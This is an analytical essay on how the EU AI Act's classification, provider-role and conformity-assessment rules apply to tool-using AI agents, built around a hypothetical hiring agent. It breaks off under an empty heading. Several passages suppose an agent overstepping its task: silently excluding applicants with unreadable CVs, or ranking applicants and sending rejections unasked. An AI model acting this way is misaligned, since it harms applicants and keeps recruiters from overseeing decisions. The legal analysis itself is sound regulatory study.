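# Conformity assessment, human oversight, transparency and cybersecurity rules applied to tool-using AI agents

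## How tool-using agents work and how the AI Act regulates AI systems

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU published it in July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it two years later. The law sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top, including social scoring. High-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, come next and must meet a long set of product requirements. The law imposes lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and generators of synthetic media, and almost none for most other software.

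An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is software outside the model that the agent can call, such as an email account, a database, a browser or a code interpreter. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before such agents were in common use, and much of the text suits something closer to an ordinary product, which its maker can test before release, secure against attackers, place under human oversight and label. Whether the same rules work for software that chooses its own next step is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how agents work.

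### The agent loop

Nearly all current agents are built around a large language model. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot send an email or open a database by itself. The developer describes the available tools in the model's input, and whenever the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for one of them, a program around the model runs that tool and feeds the result back.

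Consider a hiring agent. A software company builds it and sells it to employers. The agent reads CVs, queries a candidate database, ranks applicants, schedules interviews, sends emails and stores notes on what each recruiter prefers. One morning a recruiter at a supermarket chain asks it to find five people to interview for a warehouse manager post and to book them in for next week. The run might go like this:

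1. Goal. The program puts the recruiter's request into the model's input, along with the standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. Plan. The model writes out sub-tasks: find the job description, pull the applications, compare and rank them, check the calendars, write to the top five.
3. Tool call. The model produces a database query and the program runs it.
4. Result. The database returns 180 applications, 20 of them with a CV file that will not open. The program adds all this to the model's input.
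5. Revised plan. The model's plan made no provision for broken files. It might now email the 20 applicants for a fresh copy, or it might rank the other 160 and move on. Either way it goes back to step 3 with a new tool call.

The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of calling a tool, or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost set by the developer.

The model makes the choice in step 5 as it runs, without a rule programmed for that case. In older recruitment software, a developer would have written a rule for unreadable files, or the software would have stopped when it reached one. Here the model decides whether 20 people get a second chance or are excluded, and the recruiter may not hear of it. The action chain is the whole sequence of tool calls and intermediate decisions between the request and the final effect. It can run to dozens of steps, and the same request may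 produce a different chain on another day.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists five traits that together define an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. The guide treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model, and autonomy as a matter of degree. For example, one employer may configure the hiring agent to ask before sending each email, while another may let it go from the initial request to a booked interview without asking.

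### Context, documents, memory and weights

People say that an agent "knows" or "remembers" something in at least four situations, which have different legal consequences.

The context is the text available to the model during one session: the standing instructions, the recruiter's request and every tool result so far. The next session starts without it. Retrieved documents are stored in a database or on a website, and the agent copies them into the context when it needs them. Someone else wrote these documents, and in the hiring case the writer is often the applicant.

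Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. After a few weeks, the hiring agent may hold notes such as "this recruiter prefers people with retail experience" or "no interviews on Fridays". The agent writes these notes to a file or database, and the program copies the relevant ones into the context at the start of a later session, without changing the model itself.

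A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They change only when someone deliberately trains the model further, which produces a new version that a company can number, date and test.

Two supermarket chains can buy the same hiring agent, with identical weights and code, and six months later their agents can rank the same applicant differently because their recruiters have left different notes. A company that tracks only model versions will not see this change. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for it, since Article 3(1) includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues read those words as covering the build-up of memory as well as adjustment within a single session.

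### A product-safety law

The Act is modelled on EU law for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, in which the legislature states in general terms what a product must achieve. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk AI: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify the level.

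Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the product meets the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then. A provider that doesn't use standards must show in some other way that it has met each requirement.

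A high-risk system must then undergo a conformity assessment before release to show that it meets the legal requirements. For some products, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body in the law, takes part. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently require a notified body, so the company that builds the hiring agent would assess its own product.

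After release, the provider has to monitor how the system performs, and market surveillance authorities can investigate, impose fines and have a system withdrawn or recalled. National and European authorities share this work. If the same company developed both the agent and the model inside it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the agent's provider, with some exceptions. The 2026 amendment extended this to agents and models developed by two companies in the same corporate group. An unrelated employer that uses the agent for hiring stays under its national authority, so the same agent can have two supervisors.

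This approach suits lifts very well, because a lift stays the same after it passes inspection unless someone changes it, and everyone involved knows when an engineer replaces the motor.

### Provider, deployer, affected person

The Act hands out duties by role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In the example this is the software company. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity: here, the supermarket chain. The recruiter works for the deployer and is the person most likely to end up supervising the agent. An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests an agent's action touches, whether or not they use the agent or know of it. The 180 applicants belong in this group, including the 20 whose files would not open. (Roles can shift, and lawyers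 disagree about when, for instance after a deployer has reconfigured an agent heavily.)

The developer of the language model is usually a fourth party, because most software companies do not train their own model. They rent a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines by its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Chapter V sets duties for the developers of these models, while Chapter III sets requirements for high-risk systems, which fall mainly on the system's provider. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent built on someone else's model creates two regulatory objects, and that different companies may be answerable for each.

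The heaviest duties for models in Chapter V apply to those with "systemic risk". These are models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps performed in training) and others that the Commission designates. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated, and developers of systemic-risk models must consider agentic use when they manage risks. These duties concern large-scale dangers from the model, while Chapter III covers questions such as whether a particular agent treats applicants for a warehouse job fairly.

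### How a system becomes high-risk

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification begins by establishing whether something is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. Intended purpose means the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes the system, and there is dispute over how far a provider can use that description to avoid the high-risk class.

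An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or how it is used. The full rule is in the European Commission's *Article 6*.

The product route covers AI that is itself a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws also require a third party to assess the product. AI in a surgical robot is the standard example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A system that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery now largely follows its own regulation.

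The use route is the relevant one for hiring. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, credit and employment. Point 4(a), which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, covers recruitment and selection, in particular systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This closely matches what the hiring agent does.

A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider has to document this reasoning before release and register the system. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, that is, if it evaluates personal aspects of them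 by automated means.

The European Commission's *Employment* gives draft examples of exempt and high-risk recruitment tools, and the hiring agent performs tasks of both kinds. A tool is exempt if it only schedules interviews, only sends personalised acknowledgements of applications, or only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. (For the database example, the Commission cites the exemption for preparatory tasks but describes a narrow procedural task, which the final version should correct.) A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk. Ranking candidates is part of the hiring agent's intended purpose, so the agent is high-risk even though it also schedules interviews. Ranking people on their work history very probably also counts as profiling, in which case none of the exemptions can apply.

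In the Commission's ranking example, the tool is high-risk even though recruiters are free to review and override the scores, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A provider therefore could not avoid the classification just by arguing that the recruiter makes the final decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise concludes from the draft that, for employers, putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

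These examples have less authority than the Act. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines and released a draft on 19 May, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Details may change, but a candidate-ranking tool is unlikely to lose its high-risk classification because Annex III names the evaluation of candidates.

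Nannini and colleagues compare common types of agent and find that an agent's duties under the AI Act depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. The agent loop does not determine these duties. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds may run on the same model and much the same code as the hiring agent, but it faces little more than transparency duties. It becomes high-risk if its provider builds it into credit decisions, as does an accounting agent once it starts to assess creditworthiness.

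### The 2026 amendment and the dates

The Act's high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date given in much of the writing about the Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to begin. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the entry in the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The research-service briefing dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not fit the record in the Official Journal. The legislature said it delayed the rules because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

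| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
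| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, hiring included |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

In December 2026 the hiring agent is therefore subject to the transparency rules, which the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Its provider has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

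High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date. A company that sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged design without a conformity assessment. If the company intends the system for public authorities, both it and those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. For a product that gains new tools every few months, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change of design.

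### Where the law puts agents

The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, an entry on its help-desk site for the Act, that agents are not a separate category. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and constitute an AI system, so the existing definitions of those two things cover it. The Commission says "typically" because there is no legal definition of an agent and people use the word for quite different things. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security.

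The Commission seems to be right that the Act covers agents. Nannini and colleagues check the definition of an AI system clause by clause and find that an agent meets all of it, and that the reference to influencing "physical or virtual environments" fits tool use especially well. When they wrote, in April 2026, the Act had no legal category for agents, which they regard as a deliberate choice by a legislature that wanted a definition able to outlast changes in technology. The amendment has since added "Agentic AI", but only in a new annex of codes that set out which kinds of system a notified body may assess. The agentic code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". Another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, and most agents are such systems, so it is not obvious what remains for the agentic code to cover. The code makes no difference to the hiring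 agent, which needs no notified body.

Even when the AI Act covers an agent, the provider may not be able to do what the requirements ask. The legal scholarship that Nannini and colleagues survey finds that the Act assumes discrete products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that these assumptions come under strain when a system adapts and acts through other people's software. Four assumptions behind the Act's requirements in particular need testing against agents. Conformity assessment assumes that a system's behaviour before release is good evidence of its behaviour afterwards. The cybersecurity requirement assumes that a provider can defend a boundary between the agent's instructions and whatever strangers may write. Human oversight assumes that a person can see what the agent is doing, judge it and stop it in time. The duty to inform assumes that the provider or deployer can identify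 the people concerned and tell them that a machine is acting.

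## What counts as the assessed system, and who answers for it

Conformity assessment assumes a definite object, a definite use and a definite responsible party, an assumption product law rarely needs to spell out. All three are obvious for a lift, because the inspector can stand inside it and a plate on the wall gives the maximum load and the manufacturer's name. They are less clear for an AI agent, which may consist of several agents from several companies and may be able to do almost any office task. A customer can also become legally responsible for the agent just by putting it to a new use.

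### One system or four

Suppose the software company rebuilds its hiring agent as several agents. An orchestrating agent divides the recruiter's request among three sub-agents: an extractor that copies facts from CVs into a database, a ranker that compares the applicants, and a scheduler that books interviews and writes emails. Each has its own instructions and tools, and perhaps its own model.

If each component counts as a separate AI system, there are four here. The Commission's draft exempts tools that only organise CVs or only schedule interviews, so the company could declare the extractor and the scheduler exempt and assess only the other two.

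The European Commission wants to prevent this. Paragraph 75 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as one for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". It expressly covers agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The extractor clearly falls under this rule, because if it misses a forklift licence on the second page of a CV, the ranker never receives that information and the applicant drops down the list. The lawyer Horion welcomed the rule in the law firm Pinsent Masons' coverage of the draft because it prevents "fragmentation or artificial segmentation".

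The scheduler is a harder case. Under paragraph 76, a procedural function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. Booking comes after ranking, so the scheduler normally feeds nothing back, and the company could sell it as a separate product. But paragraph 90 withholds the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not it influences a decision. On a literal reading, even a calendar tool loses its exemption once an agent coordinates it. This is probably loose drafting, as the same sentence also refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it must mean paragraph 75. A cautious provider would still assess all four components together, because an orchestrator that can revise its own plan might start giving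 the few early interview slots to the highest-ranked applicants, and the scheduler would then affect who gets the job.

Paragraph 75 treats the combination as one system only "for the purpose of high-risk classification". It does not identify the provider of a combination whose parts come from different companies. If the software company adds a data broker's background-check agent to its product, the software company would reasonably be the provider under the Act's general definition, because it sells the combination under its own name.

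That answer applies only if somebody put the combination together before release. Horion takes the rule to mean that classification must follow the system "as deployed", but under paragraph 78 the provider judges the intended use before the system goes on the market. An orchestrator that picks its partners during a run creates combinations after that point, and nobody has placed those combinations on the market. The provider could restrict the orchestrator to a fixed list of partners. It could also describe in advance the kinds of partner the orchestrator may use, but the draft does not indicate whether that would be enough.

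All of this may still change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so the May draft remains the best evidence of how the Commission reads the Act.

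### Intended purpose when the product can do almost anything

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies, from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the software company sells its hiring agent for filling shop and warehouse jobs, a recruiter who uses it to choose a finance director is engaging in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

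Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so misuse alone cannot make the provider's system high-risk. If the system is high-risk for other reasons, the provider must consider foreseeable misuse in risk management.

A vendor might instead sell a general office agent that reads email, edits documents and searches company files. It advertises the agent for any task that staff do on a computer, but the brochure does not mention recruitment. A manager at the supermarket chain gives the agent a folder of CVs and asks for the best five. This is hard to call misuse, since ranking CVs is a task that staff do on a computer, but it is also hard to say that the vendor specified this use.

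Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission deems a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A provider cannot avoid this by forbidding recruitment in the terms of service while its examples or product positioning promote it. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. Under this rule, the office agent is high-risk even if the vendor never considered its use in hiring.

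DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that this amounts to a presumption against broadly marketed assistants and may set a high bar for their providers. Its examples of multi-purpose systems include ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Annex III covers eight areas, from education to border control, so a vendor that excludes none of them might have to show that its office agent is fit to mark exams and score borrowers as well as rank applicants.

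Another objection comes from the Act's text. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a brochure that omits recruitment does not specify it as a purpose. Paragraph 12 also relies on what is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase from the definition of misuse, although two paragraphs earlier the Commission places misuse outside the intended purpose.

The Commission's rule can be defended because the provider controls the wording, and a vendor that does not want the hiring market can easily exclude it in every document. Without some such rule, a vendor could sell a ranking tool as an office agent, show recruiters how to use it and leave every customer to do the assessment. This defence seems right for vendors that promote recruitment uses, and DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly do. It is less convincing for a vendor whose brochure is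 broad but does not promote recruitment. In that case, the Commission goes further than the words of the definition, and a court might not follow it.

The draft calls for a coherent description of the limits but does not require the vendor to block the excluded uses, so even a perfect exclusion can leave the agent able to perform them. Two office agents could have the same model and tools and be equally good at ranking CVs, yet only one would be high-risk, because the other's vendor wrote its documents more carefully. The provider's description is a decent guide to how customers will use a specialised product, but less so for a general agent, whose customers decide what to use it for with each instruction.

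### How a customer becomes the provider

Responsibility can move after a sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the relevant rules as amended in July 2026. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The supermarket chain would do this if it offered the hiring agent to its franchisees under its own brand. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
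- **Substantial modification.** It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The chain might, for instance, retrain the ranking component on its own past hiring decisions. (Whether new memory or new tools can amount to a substantial modification is a separate and difficult question.)
- **Change of purpose.** It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act expressly includes general-purpose AI systems here.

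The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. All provider duties pass to the new provider, though the original provider may still have to help.

Assuming the high-risk rules already apply, the outcome in the example of the office agent and the CVs depends on what the vendor wrote. If its materials promote the agent for recruitment, or if they are broad and paragraph 12 stays in the final guidelines, the agent was high-risk from the start. The vendor is then the provider and should have assessed it. The supermarket chain is only a deployer, because ranking CVs was already part of the agent's purpose. If the vendor wrongly treated the agent as low-risk, the chain has a serious problem, because it is using a high-risk system that nobody has assessed, but it still does not become the provider.

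Suppose instead that the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, but the chain's HR manager sets up a standing instruction to rank everyone who applies for a warehouse job. The chain has then changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It needs technical documentation, a risk-management system and a conformity assessment for software that it rents and whose internals it cannot inspect.

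DLA Piper argues more generally that the user of a multi-purpose system, not its provider, defines the intended purpose. This cannot be a correct reading of the definition, which names the provider, but it describes fairly well what happens under Article 25(1)(c) once a vendor has excluded the high-risk use.

Article 25 sets no threshold of frequency or scale, so it is unclear how much use changes a system's purpose. If the HR manager ranks CVs on a single afternoon, the vendor can call it foreseeable misuse, while an authority might see a new purpose. The more natural reading requires something like a practice that the employer has approved or knowingly tolerates, since one use doesn't establish what a system is for. However, an applicant could still lose a job because of that one afternoon's ranking.

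Agents make this uncertainty more important. Turning older office software into a recruitment product took a project and a budget, and the legal department would probably hear about it, whereas a manager can put an agent to the same use with a one-sentence instruction. The manager may not even choose the high-risk use. An agent told to clear the recruitment inbox might rank the applicants on its own and send rejections to the lower half. The chain gave it the inbox and the task, so it would be odd to hold anyone else responsible. Yet it is hard to argue that the chain modified the intended purpose when nobody there asked for a ranking.

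### What the old provider owes the new one

A supermarket chain that becomes a provider will need help from the vendor. Article 25(2) requires the vendor, as the initial provider, to cooperate closely. Since the 2026 amendment, it has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation, which is roughly what the chain would need.

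However, the duty to help does not apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a vendor of a general agent stays out of the high-risk class only by consistently excluding high-risk uses, and a vendor that has done so has probably also specified this. The vendor will therefore typically owe no documentation or access to a customer that becomes the agent's provider by changing its purpose.

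This rule can be defended, because a vendor that has told everyone not to use its product for hiring should not have to support people who ignore the warning, and because the rule gives employers a good reason to buy an agent intended for hiring instead. But the incentive only works on employers who know they are about to become providers. An employer that finds out later has little choice but to stop using the agent for hiring, because it cannot assess the agent without information about how it works.

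The Commission may yet clarify some of this. In a footnote to the draft, it announces separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of when each of the three cases applies. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, in June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidance about the value chain and substantial modification.

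### Tool suppliers and the missing contract

This section has so far treated the agent as having one vendor, but agents also depend on the companies that run their tools. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes AI value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles fixed in the Act. Article 25(4), the main provision for suppliers, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

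Contracts with tool suppliers work if the provider chooses the tools during development. For example, the software company that makes a hiring agent can sign a contract with the company that runs the candidate database the agent uses, and ask for error rates and notice of changes. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

The written agreement required by Article 25(4) does not work for a tool that the agent finds at runtime. Suppose an applicant attaches a reference letter in Polish. The hiring agent has no translation tool, so it finds a translation service in a public directory and calls it. The service translates the Polish for "shift supervisor" as "shift worker", and the applicant drops from fourth place to thirtieth. Article 25(4) seems to apply, because the service supplied a tool that a high-risk system used. But there is no written agreement, because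 neither company knew of the other before the call. The service's website may have standard terms that the agent accepted, but these are unlikely to specify what the provider of a hiring system needs for its assessment.

The provider can avoid the problem by allowing only tools from suppliers with which it has a contract. That is probably the safest reading of the current law, but it makes the agent less useful. Open-source tools partly solve the problem, because a third party that makes a tool publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence does not need an agreement. The provider then complies with the law but has no right to information from the supplier. It can read the code, but will learn little from it about a tool that depends on someone else's live database.

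Another gap arises when the employer adds the tool. Many agents let customers connect their own software, and the supermarket chain might connect a personality-test service it already uses. Article 25(4) binds the provider and the supplier. The chain is a deployer, so its contract with the test company need not address the AI Act, and the software company may not know about the connection. If the connection is a substantial modification, the chain becomes the provider and must make the agreement itself. Proposals for binding duties on tool suppliers respond to gaps like these.

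### What the agent's provider can learn about the model

The software company rents its language model, so the model's developer holds much of the information relevant to an assessment. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, guidance from an industry foundation for agent software, advises that builders need enough information from model and tool providers to test the full system.

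Article 53, in Chapter V, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies building on it, such as the software company, at least enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation covers, among other things, the model's intended tasks, how to integrate it and, in general terms, its training data. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. For models with systemic risk, the detailed evaluation results go in a separate file, which the developer must give to the AI Office on request but need not give to customers.

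Article 25(4) can add to this minimum. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. The older wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* still reproduces, did not mention models, though CERRE already read "components" as including them. The open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so in theory even the developer of a freely downloadable one needs a written agreement with the provider of every hiring agent built on it. That developer may not know who has downloaded the model, and the provider again has to seek a contract with a company it has never dealt with.

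Even where the two companies have a contract, they still have to decide what information is "necessary". Say the software company wants to know whether the model ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. It can test this itself by repeatedly sending the agent pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the ranks. It cannot tell from the results whether the cause is in the training data, whether the developer knows about the problem or whether the next version will be worse. Article 53 does not oblige the developer to have tested the model on hiring. The software company could ask for more under Article 25(4), but a small company that rents a model on standard terms is not in a strong position to negotiate.

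Developers will also invoke trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects these only in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article, even though paragraph 3 contains no duty to share information and paragraph 4 does. This looks like a drafting mistake that the 2026 amendment left in place. Recital 88 partly makes up for it by describing the help that suppliers give by written agreement as not compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. The agent's provider therefore can't count on seeing details of training or internal safety tests, even when they would help explain a result.

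### Why the one-third rule does not identify the agent's provider

The Commission has published a numerical test that bears on who is responsible when one company builds on another's model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the test, under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24.

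This test determines who provides a model under Chapter V, not who provides an agent. The software company behind the hiring agent adds instructions, tools, memory and an interface, none of which requires any training. According to the European Commission, the interface is usually what makes an agent an AI system. Even if the company fine-tuned the model with 10^21 operations, it would have used only a ten-thousandth of the original training compute, far too little to make it the provider of a new model. It would still be the provider of the hiring agent, with all the duties of Chapter III.

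A company could also cross the threshold without providing any agent. If a research firm retrained the model with half the original compute and rented the result to the software company, the research firm would have duties for the new model, while the software company would remain responsible for the hiring agent. The supermarket chain that sets the office agent to rank CVs does no training, but it can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c).

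## Conformity assessment: whether an agent's behaviour can be established before release

Article 3(20) of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether" a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). A conformity assessment therefore covers one particular system and one fixed list of requirements, unlike several things that look similar in marketing material.

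An auditor compares records or conduct with whatever criteria the client chooses or the law requires, at any point in a product's life. For example, an auditor might check whether the supermarket chain's recruiters read the CVs behind the hiring agent's rankings. This check would be useful, but it would not show that the agent meets Article 15.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, attests that a company assigns responsibilities, reviews its risks and corrects its mistakes in an orderly way. The company can still sell an agent that is bad at ranking forklift drivers without invalidating its certificate. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public quality portal, lists the standard together with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue such certificates.

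A model evaluation measures how a language model performs on a set of tasks. Even a good model can behave badly because of the instructions, tools and memory around it in the hiring agent. The provider can include evaluation results in its assessment file, but they show little about the agent's database queries or the emails it sends to applicants.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the Annex VI procedure, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring after release match the documentation. If all three checks pass, the provider signs a declaration of conformity,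 applies the CE mark and registers the system.

These steps check documents and processes. The provider tests the agent itself earlier, under the risk-management rules in Article 9, and the results enter the assessment through the technical documentation. Following the Annex VI procedure correctly does not compensate for uninformative tests.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can require further tests, and it must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. It gets access to the training and test data where necessary, and to the model's parameters as a last resort. After issuing a certificate, it audits the quality management system periodically.

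The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control under Annex VI for every Annex III use except biometrics (paragraph 2), so the hiring agent's provider assesses the agent itself. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards, but must use a notified body if the standards don't exist or they have applied only part of them. If standards are missing in hiring, the provider loses the presumption of conformity but still does its own assessment, without an agreed benchmark.

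Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of Annex VII's assessment by a notified body to hiring and the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. An outside examiner would have less reason than the provider to be lenient, but it would also have to infer from a limited number of test runs what the agent will do for the next few years.

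### Regulated products after the 2026 amendment

Products that fall under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, take a different route, set out in the third paragraph of Article 43. The 2026 amendment rewrote that paragraph but kept the basic design, in which the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. It also added an assessment of the AI quality management system, including later surveillance of it. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 still shows the old paragraph, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the new one.

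If a product also falls under Annex III, the product law's procedure applies. An agent that is a medical device and sorts emergency patients by urgency would go through the medical-device procedure. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can also assess the AI, on certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, as EU toy law has long done. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) preserves this choice. Its Recital 20 explains that a high-risk AI component does not automatically require the involvement of a notified body.

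However, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt), covering every requirement in Section 2. The only AI Act standard with a presumption of conformity in late 2026 concerns quality management under Article 17, which is in Section 3, so no manufacturer can yet meet the condition through harmonised standards. The duties for these products do not begin until August 2028.

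### The argument from too many paths

All of these procedures assume that somebody can find out before release how the system will behave. A simple argument concludes that for agents nobody can:

1. An assessment before release works only if the provider can establish in advance how the system will behave.
2. An agent can take far more paths than anyone could test.
3. So assessment before release cannot work for agents.

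There are too many paths to test. Suppose the hiring agent has ten tools and a run takes six steps, with any tool possible at each step. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) That gives 10^6, or a million, possible sequences of tool calls. At one minute per run, testing each sequence once would take almost two years.

A million far understates what the agent could do, because it counts only which tool the agent calls, and a single email tool can send any text to any address. Most of the million sequences are pointless, though, and the agent would never produce them, such as six calendar checks in a row. The provider can also reduce the number by having the program around the model offer only the three tools that make sense at each step. That leaves 3^6 = 729 sequences, and the company could run them all overnight.

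The argument's first premise is flawed, because hardly any product could pass if "establish in advance" meant checking every path. Lift inspectors do not try every combination of passengers and floors, and an online form with six questions and ten possible answers to each is still considered testable, although it also has a million combinations.

Agents are harder to test than lifts because passing one test is weaker evidence about similar cases. A lift that carries 600 kilograms safely will also carry 599, so one test covers a whole range of loads. An agent built on a language model may handle one CV correctly and mishandle another that differs only in its layout, and it may treat the same CV differently on a second run. The provider therefore needs to run many tests and analyse the results statistically.

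The Act allows providers to use statistical evidence of an agent's behaviour. Article 9(8) requires them to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero. Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements address. Since the requirements account for some unpredictability, they cannot also require the provider to know every path an agent might take. The provider has to show that the agent's behaviour stays within an acceptable range often enough in its intended use.

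### What a sample of runs can establish

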